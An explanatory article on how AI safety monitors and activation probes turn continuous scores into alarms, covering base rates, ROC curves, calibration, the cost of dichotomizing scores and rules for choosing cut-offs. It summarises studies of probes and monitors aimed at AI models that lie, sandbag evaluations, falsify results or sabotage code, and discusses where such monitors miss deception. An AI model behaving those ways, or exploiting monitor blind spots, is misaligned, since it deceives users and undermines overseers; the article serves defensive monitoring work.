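# Setting cut-offs for AI safety probes and monitors that output continuous scores

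## How a monitor's score becomes an alarm

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, check what people ask the models and what the models do in response. There is too much for people to read, so programs called monitors check it first. A monitor gives each message, action or conversation a numerical score, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. Some monitors look for people seeking help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Others look for misconduct by the model itself, such as lying to its user or sabotaging the code it writes.

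A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches a cut-off, also called a threshold, that somebody has chosen. The service may then block the reply, run a slower and more expensive check, or queue the case for a person to review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes human review for the agents that AI companies use in their own work. Reviewers examine the flagged transcripts after the agents have acted, judge whether the activity is concerning, and choose a response.

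### Where the scores come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is linear, and its score for a prompt of n tokens is

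score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and w is an equally long list of weights. The product w·xⱼ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, so every token gets a number and the prompt gets their average. Training adjusts w, together with a constant b, until attacks in a labelled collection come out high and harmless prompts low. In use, the system adds b, squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the cut-off.

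A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job. Averaging scores across tokens can miss a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt because they hardly move the mean, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

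A text classifier works from the words alone. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses Detoxify, a freely available classifier for abusive comments, to score each comment without the comment it replies to. Detoxify's sigmoid output is a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.6 or more counts as a flag. The 0.6 cut-off came from earlier research with a different classifier, Perspective, and borrowing a cut-off in this way is fairly typical. Misuse classifiers work the same way on more dangerous material. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built the ones in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. The boundary between probes and text classifiers is not strict, since the later production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage and combines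 a probe with a separate classifier in its second.

A developer can also ask a language model for a score. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can spot trouble in an agent's planned steps, the monitor is prompted to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable and 50 means no idea either way. The instructions call for precise values, "not just round numbers such as multiples of 5 or 10". In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had GPT-5.5 Pro grade from 0 to 10 its confidence that another model was lying. They counted 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb. A scale that coarse has only ten cut-offs that divide the grades into two groups, so a developer who wants an alarm on exactly 1% of harmless cases may find that none of them gives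 that rate.

### Four outcomes and a million conversations

An invented service makes the arithmetic concrete. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The share of harmful cases is the base rate, here 0.01%. Suppose that the scores of harmless conversations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and that the scores of harmful ones follow a curve of the same width around 3. Real scores are seldom so tidy. With the cut-off at 2.33, a day's traffic divides like this:

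| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 75 true positives | 25 false negatives |
| Harmless (999,900) | about 10,000 false positives | about 989,900 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. With 75 correct alarms among about 10,075, precision is 0.74%, so a reviewer who opened alarms at random would have to read roughly 134 for each harmful conversation found.

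People who hear "1% false positives, 75% detection" tend to expect something much better, and the base rate explains the gap. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When the share of harmful interactions, π, is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate, f, is tiny too. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, precision is 47.6%. The same defence has a precision of 8.3% at one attack in a thousand and 0.9% at one in ten thousand. Cutting wrong interventions to 0.1% of legitimate interactions raises precision at one in a thousand to 47.4%.

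Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a language model, in use at the company, that checks part of what employees' coding agents do and produces on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, a tool summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. Neither the monitoring models nor the employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the sabotage scenarios in the report. Precision for serious sabotage was therefore zero as far as anyone could tell, though so few full transcripts are limited evidence.

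A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless cases used to measure it. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A quoted false-positive rate is therefore incomplete unless the harmless dataset is named.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Moving the cut-off changes both rates at once. In the invented service:

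| Cut-off | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Harmless flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | 100 | 19% |

Each row is an operating point, the false-positive rate and detection rate that one cut-off produces. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Choosing a point on the curve requires judging how harmful false positives and missed detections are.

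Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called the AUROC. This area equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For the invented service, a random harmful score minus a random harmless score is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference exceeds zero is about 0.98, so the AUROC is about 0.98.

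AUROC is convenient because researchers can compute it without choosing a cut-off. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which studies how language models represent lies internally, uses it as the main measure for that reason and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. That choice is sensible for its research question. But a service that has to raise alarms runs at one cut-off, usually with a low false-positive rate, and performance there barely affects AUROC. The range of false-positive rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A monitor that caught nothing in that range and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99.

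Measurements of real monitors show milder versions of this. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that falsified their results under pressure. The falsification probe's AUROC was 0.979, almost the same as the invented service's, but it detected 56.8% of the deceptive records at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The bell curves would give 83% and 75%. The comparison is rough because the experiment counted false alarms per turn and detections per whole record, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with language-model monitors on sabotage by AI agents and found fairly similar AUROCs. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on the large model Kimi K3 did.

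A probe can rank responses well and still miss every lie at a given cut-off. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with an AUROC of 0.936 on one collection of lies. At the benchmark's prescribed cut-off, the same probe flagged none of the 139 lies in that collection. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score, honest and deceptive, doesn't change the AUROC, but it can push every lie below a fixed cut-off.

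### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on monitors use the word "calibrated" for two unrelated properties. A score is calibrated if it is a true probability, so that 70% of conversations scoring 0.7 are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* aims for this with a prompt that suggests treating the suspicion score as the probability that the agent's plan contains something unethical. A cut-off is calibrated if it produces the intended false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* uses the word in this sense for its 2% limit, and so do Cooney and colleagues when they set a probe's cut-off so that 1% of ordinary chat answers exceed it.

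A score can have either property without the other. In the invented service, a harmful conversation is e^(3s − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless one to score s. At the cut-off of 2.33, that ratio is about 12. A probe trained on data that were half harmful would convert it to a 92% probability of harm. In the live traffic, where one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, the correct probability is about 0.12%. The cut-off is still exactly right for a 1% false-positive rate, because converting scores to probabilities doesn't change the order of the conversations.

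Suppose instead that the service converted its scores into perfectly accurate probabilities and raised an alarm above 0.5, a common software default and the cut-off at which *Beyond Liars' Bench* measures recall. A conversation would then need an original score above 4.57 to trigger an alarm. The monitor would catch about six of the day's 100 harmful conversations and raise two or three false alarms. Even with accurate probabilities, the operator would still have to decide whether that result is acceptable.

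### The standard deception-probe experiment

Much of the later work on cut-offs for probes goes back to an experiment in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a linear probe could detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was deceiving someone. The researchers tried two sets of training data. One consists of the model's responses to simple role-playing scenarios, and the other pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive.

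*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on the paired design and explains how it works. The honest instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive one changes a single adjective. The researchers insert the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's answer under both instructions. They use only activations from before the point where the statement becomes true or false. Because the words of the answer are identical in both conditions, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to tell the two conditions apart. The hope is that it detects an intention to deceive rather than the falsehood of a particular sentence.

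Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a new response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. They set the cut-off so that 1% of harmless answers from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and replies unrelated to deception, would raise an alarm. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, including a simulated trader that hides its insider dealing and a model that deliberately underperforms in safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets, and at the 1% cut-off the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

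These results are strong for such a simple tool. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising for future monitoring, but judge that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The low base rate is one reason to agree. With 99% detection and 1% false positives, the invented service would catch 99 of its 100 harmful conversations, but its precision would be just under 1%.

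Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the method and could match the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes a cut-off for whole responses, but the code pooled the scores of all tokens in the harmless answers and took the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the cut-off computed per response, detection on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. A lower detection rate from the same probe implies a higher cut-off, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of harmless answers. Pooling gives longer answers more weight, which would lower the cut-off if short harmless answers tend to score high.

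Another reproduction, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), set the cut-off on 1,000 Alpaca answers and obtained an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing set, with a detection rate of 86.7% at 1% false positives. Three implementations of nearly the same probe thus have detection rates of 96%, 86.7% and 73.2%. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original team had noted that the choice of cut-off is unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, can change the detection rate greatly.

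The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to everyday chat. Natarajan and colleagues note that the original probe sometimes fired on honest responses, and that follow-up work found such probes flagging fiction and role-play. A service used by many novelists would see more false alarms than the Alpaca result predicts. The test situations also did not include a model that had learned to deceive because its training rewarded deception, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) singles out as a harder case for these monitors. In a related test, Cooney and colleagues trained models based on Qwen 27B to conceal a habit or a belief, then fitted a new probe of the same design to each. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers not flagged) was 0.52, which puts the detection rate about four percentage points above the false-positive rate,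 even though the AUROC was still 0.75.

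## What is lost when a score is reduced to yes or no

A badly placed cut-off can partly explain why Cooney and colleagues' probes ranked lies well but their alarms detected few of them. But even a well-placed cut-off loses information, because a conversation that barely reaches it triggers the same alarm as one that scores far above it. Statisticians call replacing a continuous measurement with two categories dichotomization. Their literature on it is mostly about psychology and medicine, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors.

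### The size of the loss

In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) measured the loss by how reducing a score to yes or no affects its correlation with another quantity. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

Let X be a monitor's score and Y something it should predict, such as a reviewer's rating of how serious a conversation is, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the relation is a straight line, Y = rX + noise, where the noise is unrelated to X. A cut-off c replaces X with a flag D, which is 1 when X is at least c and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of cases flagged.

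The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The noise contributes nothing to the covariance of D and Y, so it equals r times the covariance of D and X. If X is normal, the covariance of D and X is simply h, the height of the bell curve at c. The standard deviation of D is √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

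correlation of the flag with Y = r × h / √(p(1 − p))

For a split at the median, h is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the factor is 0.798. Squaring it gives 0.637, so the flag accounts for 36% less of the variation in Y than the score does.

For modest correlations, the strength of the statistical evidence depends roughly on r² times the number of cases. A median split therefore loses about as much evidence as discarding 36% of the sample. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.40. A test on the original scores has an 84% chance of detecting the relation. After a median split the chance is 63%, which the original scores would reach with 32 cases.

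The loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the middle, and monitors usually have cut-offs far out in the tail:

| Share of cases flagged | Factor on the correlation | Share of r² kept | Cases needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 16% | 0.66 | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 0.47 | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% | 14 times |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 1% | 88 times |

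At a cut-off that flags 1% of cases, h is 0.0267 and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.0995. About 7% of the information remains.

These figures assume a normally distributed score and a straight-line relation. Cohen thought that moderate departures from normality would change little, and estimated that the factors in real data would be 1% to 15% higher. The straight-line assumption matters more. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts dichotomization only when a variable is highly skewed or its relation with another is nonlinear, and rare harms are an example of a nonlinear relation. In the previous section's invented service, the odds of harm grow exponentially with the score, and a 1% flag correlates better with harm (0.07) than the raw score does (0.03). But converting the score to a probability of harm raises its correlation to about 0.30. The flag keeps about 6% of the variation that this probability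 explains, which is close to what the straight-line formula gives.

### Errors that more data does not cure

Lost power would be tolerable for a company with millions of conversations. Other consequences do not shrink as the sample grows.

Two cases with nearly the same score count as opposites if they fall on different sides of the cut-off. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) criticises this effect in medical research, where patients with nearly the same measurement end up in different groups. In the invented service, a harmful conversation is about 11.7 times as likely as a harmless one to score 2.32, 12.4 times as likely to score 2.34, and about 36,000 times as likely to score 5. With the cut-off at 2.33, scores of 2.34 and 5 get the same flag, while a score of 2.32 gets none.

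Splitting a score into two groups also hides any curve in its relationship with the outcome. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) compared 612 people's health literacy, scored from 0 to 9, with how accurately they read food labels. Health literacy accounted for 8.8% of the variation in accuracy, but only 2.0% after a split into scores of 6 or lower and 7 or higher. That is a loss of 77%, while the normal-curve formula predicts about 42% for a split at that point. Curvature probably explains much of the difference, because accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of about 5, levelled off at 6 and 7, and fell at 8 and 9. Two groups cannot show this shape. A monitor whose highest scores came mostly from harmless fiction would have the same problem, and a table of flagged and unflagged conversations would not reveal it.

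Splitting two correlated measurements into high and low groups can make one of them appear to add information when it doesn't. MacCallum and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 cases with two predictors correlated at 0.50. The first was strongly related to the outcome, and the second had a coefficient of zero when both were analyzed using their original values. After both were split at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02). Splitting the first predictor had discarded some of its information, and the second was correlated with part of what was lost. A developer who compares only the flags from two probes could likewise conclude that the second probe adds information when its score adds nothing to the first probe's score.

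The worst results come from trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the lowest p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, put the rate of false findings from this practice at around 25% to 50%, when the researcher believes it is 5%. The practice also exaggerates the difference between the groups. In their data from a trial of 207 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the "optimal" cut-off for age was 45 years when they looked at age alone and 65 when they took other risk factors into account. The researchers then randomly divided the patients into halves 50 times and searched for the best cut-off in each half. In 41 of the 50 divisions, one half gave a cut-off near 52 and the other a cut-off near 65, so whether a 60-year-old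 patient counted as old depended on which half was used.

Altman and Royston write that searching the data for the best cut-off "should never be used". In their guideline for cancer research, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012), Altman, McShane and colleagues ask researchers to describe how they determined any cut-off. The same disclosure would help readers of papers on deception probes, where there are often few harmful examples and a search over cut-offs can easily fit chance features of them.

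### The case for splitting

Researchers have kept splitting their variables regardless. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles in three psychology journals and found dichotomized variables in 110, only about a fifth of which included a justification. They often heard colleagues argue that the exact score may be unreliable but can at least be trusted to separate high from low, an argument that will be familiar to anyone who works with noisy monitors.

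MacCallum and colleagues simulated how splitting scores at the median affects reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences and not random error. The split reduced reliability from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value after the split. Reliability falls because random error moves some cases across the median, and each of them goes from one extreme of the new scale to the other.

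For *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked 66 researchers who had published work with dichotomized variables why they had split them. They also asked 53 authors from a methods journal when a dichotomized measure might do better than a continuous one. They then simulated these situations where possible. Continuous measures performed better in most of them and were never substantially worse, but dichotomized measures did equally well or better in some specific situations.

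In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (2015, *Journal of Consumer Psychology*), Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues defend splitting scores at the median. They simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples for each. They concluded that a median split is legitimate when the analysis contains one split variable and it is uncorrelated with the other predictors, which is common in experiments where researchers assign the other factors at random. They argued that researchers can make up for lost statistical power by collecting larger samples, and that missed effects pose no material risk to science because null results do not form the basis of published papers.

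The journal printed two replies. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) disputed the reasoning and reported technical errors in the simulations. *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (Rucker, McShane and Preacher, 2015) objected that median splits are statistically inefficient. In a rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci's team maintained that splits are "perfectly acceptable" when the predictors are uncorrelated. *Beyond the median split* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggested dividing a variable into three parts if one must divide it. Splitting a normally distributed variable into equal thirds keeps about 79% of the information, compared with 64% for halves.

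The defence is stronger on false findings than on lost power, but lost power matters more for monitors. A missed effect in monitoring may be an undetected attack, which is worse than the unpublished paper it may be in consumer psychology. An operator also can't enlarge the sample once the conversation is over. Finally, the defence depends on the predictors being uncorrelated, which will seldom be true of several monitors that read the same text.

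### Why the cut belongs at the end

Iacobucci and colleagues explain the appeal of splitting a score in two with the example of a doctor, who may see that a patient has symptoms to some degree but still has to decide whether to prescribe. This is a good argument for using a cut-off to make a decision, but most of the objections above are to using one in analysis. Royston and colleagues accept that sorting patients into two classes is necessary and sensible in the clinic, but object to doing so in research.

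The two positions are compatible because reducing a score to a final yes or no discards only information that would not change the decision. Suppose a service can only block a reply or let it through. Given how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above a certain level. If that probability rises with the score, the level corresponds to a single cut-off, and all scores on the same side of it call for the same action. A score of 5 is much stronger evidence than a score of 2.4, but if both lead to a block, the difference doesn't affect the outcome. The 93% of the information that a 1% flag discards matters only if the flags are used in further calculations.

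This holds only if the score already combines all the evidence and nothing later in the process depends on how suspicious the case was. Reviewers still need the score to decide which alarm to open first, and designs with more than one cut-off also need it.

Royston and colleagues recommend the same order of work for medicine, building a risk score from measurements left continuous and then dividing the patients into groups. In the liver trial this gave four groups, whose chance of surviving three years ranged from about 25% to 90%. Doctors can act on those groups, and no patient was put in one because a single measurement fell just over a cut-off.

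### Ten messages in one conversation

A monitor that scores each message separately must combine those scores into one decision about whether to raise an alarm, and applying a cut-off to each score before combining them can lose a lot of information. Suppose each conversation has ten messages. In a harmless conversation, every message's score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful one, the mean is 1 for every message, so each message gives weak evidence of harm. Within each type of conversation the ten scores are independent, and the monitor is allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations.

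If the monitor adds up the scores, totals for harmless conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. Totals for harmful conversations have the same standard deviation but a mean of 10. A cut-off of 7.36 flags 1% of harmless conversations and about 80% of harmful ones.

Suppose instead that the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any one message reaches a cut-off. Ten messages give ten chances of a false alarm, so keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per conversation requires a rate of about 0.1% per message, which means a cut-off of 3.09. A harmful message reaches that cut-off 1.8% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten harmful messages does is 1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰, or about 17%.

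Counting flags falls in between. The best such rule flags every message that scores 0.78 or more, including 22% of harmless ones, and raises an alarm at six flags.

| Rule, with false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|
| Add the ten scores, then cut | 80% |
| Cut each message, then count the flags | 60% |
| Alarm on any single message | 17% |

The underlying scores are identical in all three rows.

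Scores within a real conversation tend to rise and fall together, because the topic and the writer stay the same. If the scores of any two messages had a correlation of 0.3, adding the scores would catch only about 25% of harmful conversations, and much of its advantage would be lost.

Adding the scores is also the wrong way to combine them when the harm is in one message. If one message's score is shifted by 4 and the other nine are ordinary, the sum catches about 14% of harmful conversations, while the single-message alarm catches 82%. An alarm on any single message is equivalent to a cut-off on the highest score, which works well for an attack that takes one message but poorly for one spread over ten. A monitor that has to deal with both can combine the sum and the maximum into one score and set a cut-off on the result, but only if it still has the message scores.

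### Several monitors

A service that runs two monitors on each conversation also loses information if it reduces each score to yes or no before combining them. Suppose a probe and a text classifier make independent errors, and each scores harmful conversations two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, either monitor alone would catch 37% of harmful conversations. Adding the two scores and applying one cut-off to the sum would catch 69%. If each monitor has its own cut-off, set so that the combined false-positive rate is still 1%, the service would catch 49% by flagging conversations when either monitor raises an alarm, and 58% by flagging them only when both do.

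The "either" rule can miss strong evidence that is spread across both monitors. Its cut-offs are at 2.57, so a conversation that scores 2.5 on both raises no alarm, even though a harmful conversation is about 400 times as likely as a harmless one to get those scores. A conversation that scores 2.6 on one monitor and 0 on the other does raise an alarm, although a harmful conversation is only about 3 times as likely to get those scores.

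Royston and colleagues found a comparable result in real trial data. They predicted survival from age, the blood level of bilirubin and a few other factors. For the same patients, the model explained 60.8% of the variation in outcomes when age and bilirubin were left continuous, but 46.5% when both were split at their medians. The researchers note that these figures are slightly too high because they tested the model on the same data they used to choose it.

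Flags can also mislead a developer about whether a second monitor is worth having. Two monitors whose scores correlate at 0.90 are largely redundant. If the developer cuts each score at its median, the flags correlate at only 0.71, according to a formula that MacCallum and colleagues give for splitting both variables, so the monitors look more independent than they are.

### Comparing versions of a model

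Comparing the share of conversations flagged is often a wasteful way to check whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one. Suppose that every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. A cut-off that flagged 1.0% of the old version's conversations then flags 1.3% of the new one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 20,000 conversations from each version if they compare flag rates, but only about 1,600 if they compare average scores.

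Comparing flag rates sometimes detects a change with fewer conversations than comparing average scores. Suppose the new version misbehaves in 1% of its conversations, with scores three standard deviations higher in those, and is unchanged in the rest. The average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, which takes about 18,000 conversations per version to detect. The flag rate rises from 1.0% to 1.7%, which takes about 3,900. A developer who kept the scores can test for both kinds of change and look at several points in the tail, while one who kept only the flags can test only at the cut-off that was in force at the time.

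A fair comparison may also have to adjust for differences in what users asked of each version, and sorting their prompts into two categories can make that adjustment incomplete. In the liver trial, the treatment and placebo groups happened to differ somewhat in bilirubin, a strong predictor of death. When Royston and colleagues adjusted for bilirubin as a continuous measurement, the estimated death rate under treatment was 0.61 times that under placebo. When they adjusted for it only as high or low, the ratio was 0.76 and no longer statistically significant. Sorting prompts into "risky" and "ordinary" before comparing two models could likewise leave some of the effect of prompt differences in the result.

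## Choosing a cut-off from the ROC curve

Turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision requires choosing a point on the ROC curve. Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing it, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a 2024 review of the medical literature, concludes that there is no single standard rule. Most of the rules use only the two error rates and ignore how bad a missed attack or a false alarm would be. Each of them still implies a weighting of one error against the other, and we can work out that weighting using a rule that starts from how bad each error is.

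### The lowest-cost rule

Let M be the cost of missing a harmful conversation and A the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a conversation with a given score is harmful with probability q, raising an alarm costs (1 − q)A on average and staying silent costs qM. The alarm is cheaper when

q/(1 − q) > A/M

The left side is the odds of harm. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before anyone saw the score, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio L(s), which is how many times as likely a harmful conversation is as a harmless one to score s. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

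L(s) > (1 − π)/π × A/M

In the invented service, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the likelihood ratio at score s is L(s) = e^(3s − 4.5). If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right side is 9,999/1,000, or about 10, and the likelihood ratio reaches 10 at a score of 2.27. With that cut-off, the monitor flags 1.2% of harmless conversations and catches 77% of harmful ones. It flags a conversation when the probability that it is harmful, given its score, is above 1 in 1,001.

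The National Academies' *Appendix D* reaches the same rule for medical tests by minimizing the combined burden of both errors. At the best cut-off, the two bell curves have the same height once each is multiplied by how common its group is and by the burden of its error. The ratio of the unweighted heights is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. In the example the slope is 10, so flagging another 0.1% of harmless conversations would catch about another 1% of the harmful ones. Further along the curve, the same increase in false alarms would catch fewer additional harmful conversations.

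Some harm can remain even after a correct decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper scores each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm, which it puts at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces the harm by 80, from 95 to 15. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), so doctors should operate when the risk is above about 6%. For a monitor, M should also be the harm that an alarm prevents, which is small if the alarm only delays an attacker by an hour.

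Nobody knows precisely how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but moderate errors in the estimate raise the total loss only a little. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cut-off of 2.27 gives a daily loss equal to about 34,900 false alarms. An operator who believed the figure was 500 would choose 2.50 and increase the loss by 6%. One who believed it was 2,000 would choose 2.04 and increase it by 8%. Errors by a factor of ten increase the loss by about 50% in one direction and 110% in the other.

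### Youden's index, the corner and equal error rates

One rule is to choose the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, J = d − f. On the ROC curve, this is the point farthest above the diagonal that guessing would produce. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a comparison of five ways to choose cut-offs for health questionnaires, points out that the rule gives equal weight to sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

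That sounds neutral. In the invented service J peaks at 1.5, where the two bell curves cross, and the monitor flags 6.7% of harmless conversations and catches 93% of harmful ones. But 6.7% of the harmless group is 66,800 conversations a day, while 6.7% of the harmful group is about seven. The likelihood ratio at the crossing is 1, and putting 1 into the cost rule gives

M/A = (1 − π)/π = 9,999

When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, choosing the cut-off with Youden's index amounts to treating one missed harmful conversation as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. On a test set that is half harmful, the index gives the same cut-off but treats the two errors as equally bad. An attack does the same harm in both settings, so the index does not take that harm into account.

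Two other rules use the same two rates. The corner rule picks the point on the curve closest to the top-left corner, where a perfect monitor would be, by minimizing (1 − d)² + f². The equal-error rule picks the cut-off where the false-positive rate equals the share of harmful cases missed. In the invented service, all three rules give 1.5 because the two bell curves are mirror images.

They differ when the harmless and harmful scores have different spreads. Suppose a second monitor has the same harmless scores as before, and its harmful scores still average 3 but have a standard deviation of 2. Some attacks then score far above harmless inputs, while others score about the same as them.

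| Rule | Cut-off | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 1.42 | 7.8% | 78.5% | 9,999 |
| Closest to the corner | 1.18 | 12.0% | 81.9% | about 15,000 |
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | about 20,000 |

Moving from Youden's cut-off to the corner rule's catches three or four more harmful conversations a day and adds about 42,000 false alarms. The rules differ because the corner rule squares the two error rates. The likelihood ratio at its cut-off therefore always equals f/(1 − d), so the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the monitor's own error rates, which is hard to justify. Perkins and Schisterman showed in 2006 that, of the two rules, only Youden's index minimizes overall misclassification for a given weighting of the two errors.

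*Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* lists similar criteria, including maximizing the product of sensitivity and specificity, which would give a cut-off of 1.34 for the second monitor. In practice the differences can be small. The 2024 review tried several criteria on blood markers from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and the corner rule, the product rule and one other gave quite similar cut-offs, even where the distributions were skewed or had two peaks. Their agreement is only weak evidence that a cut-off is suitable, though, because none of them uses the base rate or considers how harmful each type of error is.

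### Highest F1

Machine-learning papers often choose the cut-off with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In counts,

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all harmful cases)

F1 depends on the base rate because it includes precision, but the trade-off it implies between false alarms and missed harm is less obvious. F1 is twice the number of harmful conversations flagged, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number harmful. Suppose the developer lowers the cut-off slightly and the monitor flags one more conversation, which is harmful with probability q. The numerator grows by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, so F1 rises only if 2q is greater than its current value. At the cut-off that gives the highest F1, a conversation scoring right at the cut-off therefore has a probability of harm equal to half of F1.

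In the invented service, the highest F1 is 0.22, at a cut-off of 3.88. There the monitor catches 19 of the day's 100 harmful conversations and raises about 53 false alarms. The probability of harm at this cut-off is 11%, so the cut-off is right if a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm. A better monitor would have a higher F1, and choosing the cut-off with the highest F1 would then give a miss less weight relative to a false alarm, until the two counted equally at a perfect F1 of 1.

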